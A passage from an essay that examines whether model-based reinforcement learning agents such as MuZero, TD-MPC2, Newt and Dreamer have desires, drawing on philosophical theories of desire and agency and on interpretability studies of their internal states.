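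The agent chooses every action it takes in the world by this procedure, so predicted reward guides its choices at least as directly as in MuZero. Predicted reward plays a much smaller part in learning. The value function's target is one observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with no search value. The policy, which supplies some of the candidate sequences, learns to pick actions that the value function rates highly, rather than to copy the planner. Predicted reward can still influence learning by affecting which experiences the agent has, and its errors shape the shared encoder, as in MR.Q, but it isn't part of the learning signal itself. With this design and the same settings throughout, Hansen and colleagues beat the earlier agents they tested in each of the four groups that made up their 104 tasks.

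Newt is the successor, and it brings back some of what TD-MPC2 left out. Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained one agent on 200 tasks at once, with a written instruction for each. Newt has the same kind of reward predictor and the same value target. But its policy now has an extra term in its loss:

policy loss = (policy's action − recorded action)² − value of the policy's action − a bonus for staying varied

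with the first term counting ten times in the default settings. Half of the recorded actions come from Newt's own past behaviour, which it chose mostly by planning, and half come from demonstrations. The term therefore teaches the policy to copy the planner, much as MuZero's does, though it copies a single action where MuZero copies the search's visits to all of them. The demonstrations come from TD-MPC2 agents, each trained on one task, and those agents plan too. So some of what Newt's policy learns goes back to predicted rewards inside *other* agents.

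| Agent | Value target | What the policy learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuZero | ten observed rewards + search value | visits in the search |
| MuZero Reanalyze | five observed rewards + a recent copy's value | visits in the search, mostly repeated afresh |
| TD-MPC2 | one observed reward + next value | the value function |
| Newt | one observed reward + next value | the value function, planned actions and demonstrations |

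Hansen and colleagues also ran Newt without planning, letting the policy act alone, and it did worse in most of the ten groups of tasks. Just after Newt had learned from the demonstrations, however, planning did worse than the policy alone because the value function was still inaccurate. The researchers therefore made the planner rely on the policy at first and gradually phased this out over the first 12 per cent of training.

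Newt normally looks three steps ahead and plans again after every step. The Newt paper also tested the agent on long sequences of actions, planned in advance and carried out without new observations. The paper describes the results as close to normal play in most tasks, but its own figures are less encouraging. On four tasks the agent kept on average 60 per cent of its normal performance after 24 such steps, and on four others 24 per cent after 48. On the Atari game *Assault* it kept 8 per cent. MuZero's plateau near 100 simulations suggests the same limit. Predicted rewards are a good guide to action mainly when the agent keeps observing its environment and planning again.

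Newt is generally weak on Atari, with an average score of 0.13 out of 1, about the same as agents that only imitate the demonstrations. This score can't be fairly compared with MuZero's, because Newt read the console's raw memory instead of the screen and played short games of 1,000 steps. Hansen and colleagues also point out that Atari games have little in common, so an agent can reuse little of what it learns in one game in another.

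How much planning matters for this family is still in dispute, since MR.Q kept up with Newt without any. It also matched or beat Newt when Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained both agents for 50 million steps and when they gave them camera images. Newt's own test without planning doesn't contradict this, because an agent built around a planner will probably do worse without it, whereas MR.Q's policy learned to act without one from the beginning. An agent that plans with predicted rewards depends on them to play well, even if a different agent could match it without them.

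*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) introduced 427 hours of video from 210 control tasks, including some human play, with the true reward recorded. A predictor trained on this data would learn from rewards that other players received, and an agent could then use the predictor's forecasts to plan its own actions.

### Acting for a reason, and wanting something

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward with a model are also capable of a form of agency "which may reasonably be called action for reasons".

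The worked example shows why this is attractive. A plain policy picks A because picking A in similar situations led to reward during training, whereas a searching agent picks A partly because its model predicts that A will lead to a prize. If that prediction changes, the searching agent picks B without new training. We expect roughly the same of a person who acts for a reason, such as someone who stops going to a shop on hearing that it has closed. Whether agents like MuZero adapt this well when their rewards really change is an experimental question, which a later section takes up. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly defines agents, explicitly including artificial ones, by an essential ability to model what would happen if they acted in various ways.

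MuZero plays well even with a single simulation, which involves no forward search, and this is an awkward case for Butlin's view. On that view, an engineer could turn an agent that acts for reasons into one that doesn't by changing one setting, and a spectator might hardly notice. People change in a similar way when they work out a route to the office and then, some months later, walk it without thinking. Whether an action is done for a reason depends on how it came about, and the quality of the play is poor evidence of that.

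On an old and popular view in philosophy, to act for a reason is to have a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, I go to the kitchen because I want coffee and believe there is some there. In MuZero, the predicted reward looks much more like the belief. It is an estimate of how much reward a step will bring, and training changes it when the observed reward is different. The desire would correspond to the rule that makes the search select for higher totals. So Butlin can be right about forward search even if the predicted reward is a forecast and not a desire.

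Butlin's earlier paper, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, suggests something similar about the predictor taken alone. In his view, reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals, and supervised learning is not. In supervised learning, a system learns to match its outputs to given answers, as a spam filter does. Every reward predictor in these agents learns this way, from pairs of a step and the reward that followed, so if such a network has a goal, it has one because of the larger agent that uses it. MuZero's policy also learns by copying answers, but those answers come from a search that ranks actions by what they lead to, which is how the consequences of acting affect the policy.

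Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, come closer to treating the prediction itself as goal-directed. They argue that the representations in planning agents stand for the expected outcomes of actions, and that they succeed by helping the agent collect reward rather than by being true. This fits MuZero's hidden states well but its predicted rewards less well, because those are trained only for accuracy. They also note that an agent must not be able to set its own reward, since it could then treat anything that happened as the best possible outcome. Fitting the predictor to observed reward prevents this in MuZero. Their analysis deliberately leaves out learning, which Schroeder's theory depends on, and covers only how representations control action.

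On that theory, TD-MPC2's predicted rewards, like MRS.Q's, do not constitute anything as a reward, however much they look like desires from the outside. They help to choose every action but never serve as a reward term. Schroeder can accept this result because he doesn't count moving us to act as part of what a desire is.

The case does challenge his method, however. In the brain, he found a single system behind both learning and movement. In TD-MPC2, the predicted reward guides the agent's actions, while the observed reward is used to train it. A search for a common cause of both effects would find no single part, and it isn't obvious why learning should then take priority. Someone who began with TD-MPC2 instead of monkeys might well have concluded that desire is whatever guides the planner.

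MuZero's policy learns to copy the results of a search, and it is unclear whether this is the kind of learning the theory requires. In favour, the agent's dispositions change towards whatever the model predicts to be rewarding, and they would have changed differently if the predictions had been different. Against this, the learning lacks the mathematics that Schroeder asks for, since it has no reward term and no expected reward to subtract from it. It also has no proper place for the strength of a desire, which Arpaly and Schroeder measure by the size of the desire's contribution to the reward-based learning signal. In reward-based learning, multiplying both the reward and the expected reward by ten makes that signal ten times as strong. MuZero's search rescales its averages to run from 0 to 1, so multiplying every predicted reward and value in the tree by ten would produce the same visit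 counts and teach the policy the same thing.

Pober's theory fits MuZero more easily. It locates desire in the expected reward that drives action and learning, and MuZero's search value does both, since the averages behind it guide the choice of action and it is the last term of the value target used in training. That expectation is calculated partly from the predicted rewards.

A defender of the reward theory could loosen it to count any lasting change in what an agent tends to do that depends on how rewarding the agent predicts something to be. MuZero would then qualify, and so would Newt, because its policy copies planned actions. TD-MPC2 would still fail, or would qualify only through the experiences its planner collects. The difference between an agent with desires and one without would then be a single term that Hansen and colleagues added to a loss function because their value estimates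 were unreliable on some tasks.

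## MuZero in Go, chess and shogi: planning by value when reward comes only at the end

In Atari games, MuZero can score points throughout play, and its search adds up the points it predicts. In Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), it gets a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reward predictor would be of little use here, and DeepMind appears to have left it untrained.

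The sources don't fully agree on whether MuZero's training counts reward errors in board games. The general formula in the MuZero paper includes a reward error, and a footnote mentions the kind of error that applies to rewards in board games. In the appendix on training, however, Schrittwieser and colleagues write that in board games "we omit the reward prediction loss", and their summary of the equations sets this loss to 0 for such games. DeepMind also released pseudocode, a simplified program that shows how the algorithm works. In the GitHub user ipsec's copy, *MuZero pseudocode*, the reward error counts in every game, including board games.

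The appendix is probably the better guide to the agents DeepMind tested, because it describes those runs, whereas the pseudocode is a single program for both Atari and board games. In *MuZero Intuition*, a later guide to the algorithm, the paper's lead author, Schrittwieser (2020), writes that games with feedback only at the end "can be modeled purely through value estimates". His basic formula for choosing moves has no reward term.

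The reward predictor would matter little even in the pseudocode's version. In a 200-move game, only one in forty of the five-move training stretches includes the last move, and in the others the correct reward is 0 throughout. A search from the opening also doesn't get near the end of the game, so the predicted rewards along every path it explores would be about 0.

The versions do differ in how they handle finished games. MuZero's search has no rule for recognising checkmate, so it can go on imagining moves after the game is over. With a trained reward predictor, the winning move brings a predicted reward of 1 and everything after it is worth 0, as in the pseudocode. Without one, the value function has to give the 1 instead, and keep giving it however far the search continues. It seems able to do so. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero on small-board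 Go and on Gomoku (five in a row), with an extra network that turned its hidden states back into pictures of the board. In a Gomoku search, the pictures became blurred for positions beyond the end of the game, but the value estimates stayed consistent.

### Learning from the result

In board games, the value function's target for every position is simply the result:

z = u_T

where u_T is the reward at the last move, T. In Sutton's weather example, MuZero is now the forecaster who waits until Saturday and then corrects Monday's forecast. If the value function gives Black 0.2 in some middle-game position and Black goes on to win, the error is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and training raises the estimate. If Black wins eight games in ten from positions like this one and loses the other two, the estimate settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Leaving draws aside, a value is a probability of winning on a different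 scale.

The search is also simpler because every predicted reward is 0 and there is no discount, so the total for a path is just the value of the position at its end. MuZero still averages these totals for each move, but it reverses the sign whenever the turn passes, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. If the positions after invading a corner average 0.4 and those after a quiet move average 0.1, most of the 800 simulations will go to the invasion, and MuZero will probably invade. The policy then learns to match the visit counts, as in Atari, so the value estimates affect the policy as well as the choice of move.

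Without predicted reward, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it in Go with a smaller network. Longer searches also helped far more than in Atari, where MuZero does use predicted reward. The Go player trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, yet at up to 10 seconds per move it still did as well as a search with a perfect simulator. Guei and colleagues likewise found that the learned model was more accurate in their board games than in their Atari games, so extra simulations kept improving play.

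### A player that wants nothing?

If MuZero's desires are in its reward predictor, then it wants things when it plays *Ms. Pac-Man* but wants nothing when it plays Go, even though it plays Go better than any human. One could accept this, since chess programs with hand-written evaluation formulas planned very well for decades and few people thought they wanted to win.

But the disagreement between the appendix and the pseudocode makes this answer awkward. If two agents learned Go, one trained with the reward error and one without, the first would have an extra output that is 0 at nearly every move and 1 at a won ending. The two could play the same moves for the same reasons until the game was almost over, so it is hard to believe that only the first wants to win.

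If MuZero wants anything in Go, the desire must lie somewhere other than the reward predictor, and the obvious candidate is the value function. Pober, who identifies desire with expected reward, can locate the desire there directly. But a value of 0.6 is by itself only a forecast, like the win probability shown during a televised match. If an engineer changed one sign in the search so that it favoured moves with low average values, MuZero would play to lose, even though the value function would have the same weights and make the same forecasts. So whatever makes the forecast part of a desire has to include the rule for using it.

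### Byrnes's agent and its editor

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives an account that applies with or without a separate reward predictor. He imagines an agent called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a "little demon" that can edit them. If DEDRA desires some outcome at 10 points and it brings a reward of −5, the demon notices the gap and lowers the desirability of, for example, whatever she was thinking about at the time. The demon follows rules of thumb, without understanding the world or what her desires mean.

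In a real agent, the learned reward predictor and value function make up DEDRA's desires, and the learning procedure is the demon. The true reward function is "a thing in the world", outside DEDRA. DEDRA and the demon maximise reward as a system, but DEDRA by herself pursues whatever the demon's edits have led her to want, which may not be reward.

Byrnes cites MuZero to explain why such an agent benefits from having both a reward predictor and a value function. If the value drops from 5 to 2 between one imagined step and the next, a predicted reward of 3 for that step makes the figures consistent (with no discount), because the agent has collected the missing 3. Without a reward predictor, the agent can't tell whether it has collected a reward or its value estimates are inconsistent. In Go, no reward arrives before the end of the game, so none could explain such a drop. The predictor is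 therefore unnecessary, and the value function alone carries DEDRA's desires. The demon then learns what to correct only once per game, when the result comes in.

Byrnes's view handles the move from Atari to Go better than any view that singles out the reward predictor, but it relies on a very broad notion of desire. He includes anything that leads an agent to choose one available action over another. MuZero's search also gives a bonus to moves that the policy rates as probable, so on a literal reading the policy's habits are desires too. His more careful definition, a function that takes a possible plan or thought and returns how desirable it is, fits the value function better. But it still counts MuZero's value estimate as a desire, even though MuZero learned it purely to predict who will win.

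A later exchange on the forum LessWrong, about a post by another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, called *What is the alignment problem*, separates ideas that Byrnes combines. Wentworth thinks that the human brain treats its rewards as evidence. It explains them as effects of the values it attaches to things in the world, so its model of reward includes values alongside other possible causes. When rewards and values don't match, as with heroin, the brain can conclude that the rewards don't reflect its values at all. The framework comes from Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which proposed artificial agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function, a measure of how good outcomes are, instead of maximising the signal.

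Byrnes replied that this describes desires, not what people ordinarily call values. Someone with an itchy nose desires to scratch it but wouldn't say they value scratching it. Someone who stays in bed past the alarm desires to be there but, if asked, would probably deny that it fits their values. For Byrnes, valuing something also involves liking the idea of oneself doing it. Wentworth agreed that this kind of reflection is a large part of values, but he counted scratching an itchy nose as a value too, just not a very important one.

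Wentworth's distinction between reward and values makes sense for people but hardly applies to MuZero. It requires a learner that can attribute a reward to something other than its values, and MuZero can only fit the numbers it receives. If a faulty scoring program awarded the game to whoever passed first, MuZero would learn to pass first, and nothing in its training would let it treat the score as wrong. When the scoring is correct, the reward for winning is evidence only of having won, so a model of the reward and a model of what is good would be the same.

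### Evaluating positions that never occur

In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a system would need, besides consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. One of his test cases is AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that came before AlphaZero. AlphaGo's value network does the same job as MuZero's value function.

Butlin proposes that such a state picks out something present or imagined, such as an action or a situation, and motivates a response that amounts to evaluating it, like pursuing or avoiding it. If past conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, you aren't evaluating the junction. He adds, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking instead of causing action directly.

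AlphaGo's value network fits this description well. It evaluates positions that may never occur on the board, and its estimates change the probability of moves that would lead to them. The action values of Q-learning fit less well because they come at the end of the evaluation process. Butlin compares them to feelings of motivation.

All of this can happen after training has finished, and Butlin notes that "reward signals and learning are not needed". Reward is often a worse candidate than value. In ordinary model-free training, it arrives after the network has processed its input, so it changes the weights but not how that input was processed. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, when there are no moves left to choose.

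This doesn't strictly contradict Schroeder, because Butlin is discussing feeling, not desire. But anyone who accepted both views and thought AlphaGo was conscious would have to say that it finds an imagined win pleasant and steers towards it without wanting it. That combination is strange, and most people would probably see it as a reason to doubt one of the views.

Butlin's conditions may be the weak point. A car's route planner evaluates imagined routes, drops the slow ones and uses the scores to decide which roads to examine next. It seems to satisfy every condition on his list except consciousness, so that condition alone would exclude it. Butlin says that the theory needs a more complete account of what these states must do.

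### Is the value only borrowed?

The reward theorist can reply that a strong position in Go is like money. People want money for what it buys, so a theory of intrinsic desire doesn't have to explain that want in the same way as the want for food. A strong position is likewise worth having because it leads to a win. On this view, MuZero's values are derived wants at most, and the thing wanted for its own sake, if there is one, is winning.

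MuZero's training supports this up to a point. The learning signal for the value function is

learning signal = result − value

with the result as the reward term and the value as the expectation term. The values also continue to depend on the results for as long as training lasts. If DeepMind reversed the scoring and carried on training, the values would eventually reverse too, much as money would lose its appeal if shops stopped taking it.

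Someone who wants money for food combines a desire for food with a belief that money will get it. An agent with a reward predictor similarly combines two things: its model predicts that a path leads to a reward, and the predictor estimates how large the reward is. In Go, MuZero has only a single number for a position, which already combines how likely a win is with how much a win is worth. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, an 80 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of losing gives 0.6, and so does a 60 per cent chance of winning with a draw otherwise. During play, MuZero has no separate estimate of what winning is worth from which it could derive the value of a position.

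The derivation happened during training, and that isn't enough to make a want derivative now. For example, a miser may first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake.

A defender could point to finished games. The value of a position is supposed to be the reward still to come, which is 0 once a game has ended. But because MuZero has no reward predictor here, its value function has to give 1 to a game already won. It is then registering a win rather than forecasting one, and one could say that it contains a want for winning and, derived from that, wants for the positions that lead there.

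That restores the structure of the money example, but it doesn't satisfy Schroeder's theory. On that theory, winning is a reward for MuZero only if MuZero's own representation of winning contributes to the learning signal through the reward term. The 1 in that term comes from the program that scores the game, while the network's own 1 appears only as the expectation, which the signal subtracts. If the network failed to represent the win, the reward term would be the same.

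The reward theorist could reply by counting the scoring program as part of the agent. It classifies the final position as a win or a loss and passes the result to the learning process, which is roughly what Schroeder thinks the orbitofrontal cortex does for us. The textbook boundary of the agent doesn't count against this, since it excludes even what an animal's own body computes. On this wider view, MuZero does want to win for its own sake, and the comparison with money works. The desire would then belong to code that never chooses a move and that MuZero doesn't need for playing after training.

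## What MuZero's internal states stand for

On Schroeder's theory, MuZero has no desire to win unless something in it represents winning, even if the scoring program counts as part of the agent. The same goes for clearing bricks or eating ghosts in an Atari game. UNREAL probably met this requirement, at least modestly, because its shared layers had to tell apples from bare walls. MuZero is a harder case, because DeepMind deliberately left open what its hidden states represent.

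MuZero's hidden states are trained only to yield accurate predictions, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that a hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". In the Atari game *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a hidden state consists of 9,216 numbers, and nobody has assigned any of them to represent the ball. If the numbers recorded only how much reward was coming, reward would be MuZero's only possible goal.

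### Same values, different worlds

This design is based on value equivalence, the idea that a model is good enough for planning if imagined courses of action yield the same total reward in the model as in reality, whatever its states are otherwise like.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this exact. Take a policy and any function v that gives each state a number. From a given state, a model yields an update:

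update = average of (reward + discount × v(next state))

where the average covers the actions the policy might take and the states they might lead to. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if they yield the same updates in every state for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the kitchen robot serves a guest who is equally happy with coffee and tea, so that pouring either brings a reward of 1. A full pot of either is then worth 1, and with a discount of 0.9, brewing either is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. One model could keep coffee and tea apart. A second could have a single state, "full pot", that both kinds of brewing lead to. A third could wrongly predict that brewing coffee produces tea. All three give 0.9 for brewing either drink, so the robot plans equally well with any of them. But nothing in the second model represents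 coffee being in the pot, so a robot using it can't want coffee in particular.

A second guest, who pays 1 for coffee and 0.5 for tea, changes this. Brewing coffee is still worth 0.9, but the third model now gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for it. The second model has only one number for a full pot, so it can't be right about both drinks. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one as the sets of policies and functions grow. In a finite world with known rewards, only the true model remains if both sets are varied enough. They see the freedom to ignore differences as an advantage, because a network of limited size that tries to predict everything may miss a simpler model that would have allowed perfect planning.

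MuZero has less freedom to merge situations than the guest example suggests. Suppose the robot also earns a reward of 1 for plugging itself in when its battery is low. A full pot and a low battery now have the same value, but MuZero couldn't merge them, because it predicts the reward for each action, and pouring earns a reward in only one of them. The policy differs too. MuZero can safely merge two situations only if the same actions suit both and lead to the same rewards. Coffee and tea for an indifferent guest meet that condition, and their merged state still represents a fact about the kitchen, that there is a hot drink in the pot.

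*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) analyses MuZero's loss in terms of value equivalence. The theory describes what MuZero's internal states can omit, but the network may keep far more than it needs.

### Looking inside

The simplest test used MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get up a hill and its position and velocity describe the situation completely. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained agents whose hidden states had only four or eight numbers, then projected those states into three dimensions. At the start of training, every situation mapped to nearly the same point. By the end, the points had spread into a curved sheet that largely preserved the grid of positions and velocities, although the training objective did not require this.

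Situations with low value lay towards one side of the sheet and those with high value towards the other. Some situations that differ only slightly in position and velocity ended up far apart, because the car has to take a long way round to get from one to the other. The hidden states thus reflected both how the car can move and how well it was doing. But because the network's input was already just position and velocity, this shows that MuZero kept the information, not that it could have extracted it from a picture.

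De Vries and colleagues also found that MuZero gives the same situation, such as a car near the flag, one hidden state when the agent observes it and another when the agent imagines it. They took a successful run and computed its hidden states both from the real observations and by feeding the first state and the actions through the dynamics function. The two paths should have coincided, but they ran through different regions. Nothing in MuZero's loss pulls them together.

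A further test is evidence that the imagined states still stand for something. The researchers let agents see the real situation only once every so many steps, so they had to rely on imagined states in between. All the agents still solved the task with one observation every ten steps, although training had run the model only three steps ahead. One variant, with an extra penalty for differences between the two codes, solved it with one observation in 200 steps, the length of a whole attempt. The test had a single repetition, so the ranking of the variants is unreliable.

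Guei and colleagues examined larger games, using decoder networks to redraw Go and Gomoku boards and the screens of *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong* from MuZero's hidden states. The decoders reproduced the stones accurately for familiar board positions. The Atari pictures had roughly the right outlines, but the ghosts in *Ms. Pac-Man* were blurred and the ball in *Breakout* was missing. When the dynamics function ran the state forward, the board pictures stayed good for several moves but were blurred by the twentieth, and the Atari pictures deteriorated sooner.

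Unfortunately, the decoder was not a neutral observer. Its errors counted in the loss that trained the whole agent, so it pushed the hidden states to contain whatever it needed for redrawing. The pictures can't tell us what an ordinary MuZero would have kept. A better clue comes from *Breakout*, where the researchers varied how heavily the redrawing errors counted:

| Weight on redrawing errors | Redrawn pictures | Average score |
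| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | mostly wrong | 384 |
| 15 | mostly wrong | 382 |
| 25 | much better | 359 |
| 35 | much better | 359 |

Training also penalized these agents for differences between the two codes. Without this penalty, the scores ranged from 331 to 367, again with no clear trend. Agents whose states decoded into poor pictures played as well as the others, so MuZero doesn't need a state from which a decoder can redraw the screen.

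A hidden state can contain information that is missing from the decoded image. An agent can't score over 350 points in *Breakout* without returning the ball many times, and its policy and value function have no input except the hidden state. The hidden state must therefore contain some information about the ball, even when the decoder leaves it out. The decoder may omit the ball because it covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the training loss.

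In Gomoku, MuZero's hidden states come closest to representing winning. The value estimates held steady beyond the end of a game while the decoded boards blurred, and they stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves. In one search tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the estimate didn't move in White's favour. The hidden state seems to retain who won after it has lost the positions of the stones. But the value is 1 both for a game that is won and for one that is certain to be won, so these estimates can't show whether MuZero distinguishes the two.

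### Accurate where it has been

If a hidden state stands for a situation, it should support predictions about what would happen after various actions, including unusual ones. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this with 30 agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on *Breakout*. They ran the same sequence of actions in the real environment and in the model, then compared the discounted sums of observed and predicted rewards. They left out the value function, so the test isolates the reward predictor and the hidden states it uses.

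For the actions MuZero itself would choose, the error was close to zero over short stretches and grew over longer ones. Across all possible eight-action sequences in Cart Pole, and all four-action sequences in Lunar Lander and Breakout, the error was larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave poor estimates for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test covered only five steps.

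He and colleagues then ran the search without the policy's guidance and replaced the value function with random play inside the model. This failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, and in Cart Pole it did much worse than the same search with a perfect simulator. With the policy's guidance, the search improved on the policy alone in the two control tasks but not in *Breakout*. The policy apparently keeps the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This test is harsher than normal play, in which MuZero has its value function. In the same experiments, MuZero did substantially better in normal play with search than without.

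In Grimm's terms, MuZero's model is roughly value equivalent for a small set of policies close to MuZero's own. Its states can therefore merge situations that differ only in the results of actions MuZero rarely takes. The states may still represent the ball and the paddle, just as someone who has never driven on ice can represent the road but misjudge what braking does there.

MuZero's states are therefore probably about something in the game, as Schroeder's theory requires. Their contents are coarse and hard to put into words, but "a ball is coming that I can return from here" is probably closer than "the ball is at this position". It is a separate question whether the *predicted reward* computed from such a state is about the ball or about the reward signal that follows.

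### Agents that have to redraw what they see

In DreamerV3, a decoder has to reconstruct the agent's observations from its internal state. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes this state as having two parts, a memory of past events and a code for the present input. The reward predictor uses the same state to predict reward.

To find out what shapes DreamerV3's state, Hafner and colleagues tested altered versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. In one version, the reward and value predictors still learned, but their errors no longer adjusted the state. In another, errors in reconstructing the input no longer adjusted it. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors. DreamerV3's reward predictor therefore works from a state that would probably be much the same if the task rewarded something else, whereas everything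 that shapes MuZero's state comes directly or indirectly from reward.

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) made Dreamer more like MuZero. Its agent's states are learned by predicting rewards, values, whether the episode continues, and which action the agent has just taken. A decoder still learns to reconstruct the images, but its errors don't affect the rest of the network, which makes it a fairer test of what the states contain than the one in the MuZero study. It produced accurate pictures even of imagined steps. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds of simulated robot tasks with unrelated videos, DreamerV3 modelled the videos, sometimes at the expense of the robot, while MuDreamer mainly modelled the robot. A state can thus hold much of the visible scene without being trained to reconstruct it, and what it drops is mostly irrelevant to the task. MuDreamer's states are also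 trained to be predictable from one step to the next, unlike MuZero's, so the result may not fully apply to MuZero.

Training on images doesn't guarantee an accurate model of the world either. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model faithful if different real situations always get different internal states, and if predicting the next internal state gives the same result as observing the next situation and encoding it. Value equivalence doesn't require the first condition, since it lets a model give different situations the same state. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and a third model, LeWM, on three simple control tasks, and none was faithful. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards although their imagined states soon drifted from the real ones. On CartPole, the predictions of the models that learned from images were visibly wrong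 within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. Small networks trained to recover positions and velocities from the internal states did well on positions in most cases, with errors 0 to 7 per cent as large as with scrambled data, but less well on velocities, at 3 to 22 per cent. The internal states of such agents are therefore better suited to representing the pole's angle than how fast it is falling.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, came closer to reward by looking for the game score. Zhang trained simple probes on the internal states of IRIS and DIAMOND, two models that learn to predict the next screen in Atari games. In *Breakout*, the probes recovered the score and the paddle's position almost exactly, but so did probes trained on raw pixels, so this result is uninformative. The ball's horizontal position is a better test. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes recovered it at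 0.85 for IRIS and 0.81 for DIAMOND, while the raw-pixel probe did worse than guessing the average. Zhang also shifted IRIS's states along the direction that encodes the ball or the paddle, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. This shows that the direction affects the predictions, but Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

Finding the score in a state doesn't show that the model treats it as important, since a model that predicts screens has to reproduce the score anyway. *CausalDreamer* (2026) addresses this in Dreamer 4, whose image code is learned without reward and so doesn't explicitly separate what matters for reward from what doesn't. The method keeps the image code unchanged and re-encodes it into four groups of numbers, according to whether the agent can control what they represent and whether it is relevant to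 reward. Only two of the groups are used to predict reward, and changes to the background show up in the other two. The method scored 14 per cent higher than the original model on tasks without distractions.

### Is dividing up the world a way of valuing it?

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that one environment can support several different internal states, depending on what the training is for. If an agent's goals influence how it divides up situations, perhaps the division is part of what it values. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that this is true of people.

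Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in the rule against mixing meat and dairy or feels bound by it. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she might have eaten differently if she had asked whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent because she has rejected her old values but still sorts her options by them.

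Aronowitz first argues that the way people divide up situations contains information about their values that one couldn't work out from what they currently find rewarding. She then argues that this information has intelligible causes, such as upbringing, culture and language. In one study she cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when someone changed direction, as French verbs do, and German speakers didn't. She concludes that dividing up situations is better understood as part of valuing than as just a by-product of it. The evidence for the first claim is thinner than for the second. The language study shows that divisions have causes other than present reward, but it is a stretch to call a habit of marking turns a value. Aronowitz says she knows of no direct test of whether old values survive in new planning, as in Masha's case.

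Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) go further in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, proposing that goals and the division of experience into states arise together. If you only want to reach the park, all the routes there count as one. If you also want coffee from your favourite café on the way, the routes that pass it count as different from those that don't.

Aronowitz makes an exception for some designed agents. Imagine that engineers want a robot to get out of hedge mazes quickly. They fix the reward first and then look for the division of the maze that maximises

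value of a division = usefulness of the best plan made with it − cost of computing with it

A robot that trims a hedge maze would need to represent the height of the hedges, while one that walks through it might need only a floor plan. You could guess each robot's job from how it divides the world into states, but the reward determined that division. On this view, the division in such agents only reflects their values, which lie in the reward signal alone.

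MuZero seems to resemble the maze walker because training, rather than an engineer, determines how it groups situations. De Vries and colleagues note that the training targets all derive from reward. If the robot is rewarded for hot drinks, it has reason to merge coffee and tea, but if it is rewarded more for coffee, it has to separate them. DeepMind chose some things independently of any game's reward, such as the 6 × 6 grid and the number of past screens. Those choices are the same for every Atari game, so we can't use them to tell what MuZero values in any of them.

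DreamerV3 fails to qualify for the opposite reason, which is that its states carry too little information about its goals. They are trained mainly to reconstruct the input, so reward doesn't determine them, and in that respect DreamerV3 resembles a person more than MuZero does. The agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) separate the two further. While they explore, task reward can train a reward predictor, but the predictor's errors don't update the world model. Reward does update the world model when the agents later adapt to a task from a small amount of experience. But on Aronowitz's account, a way of dividing the world into states carries information about values by ruling out some goals, as a floor plan without heights rules out trimming hedges. A state that keeps nearly everything on the screen rules out almost nothing. Aronowitz's argument needs a division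 that carries information about goals and has a substantial source other than reward. MuZero's meets only the first condition, and DreamerV3's meets only the second.

A MuZero would be more like Masha if it first learned to serve the guest who prefers coffee and then the guest who doesn't mind. Its states might go on separating coffee from tea for a long time, since merging them would bring little benefit. That separation would come from the old reward, not the present one. But it is hard to see it as a remaining preference for coffee, because once the value function had adjusted to the new reward, the robot would value both pots equally and brew either. Unlike Masha's old question, which still changes what she has for lunch, the old distinction would have no effect on what the robot serves.

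## Dreamer: learning to act from predicted rewards

MuZero learns its values mostly from observed rewards and trains its policy to match the results of a search. Dreamer, like the second kitchen robot, trains its policy on imagined trajectories and then acts directly from that policy. Dreamer's reward predictor supplies the reward term of its learning signal, and on Schroeder's theory that is where we would look for a desire.

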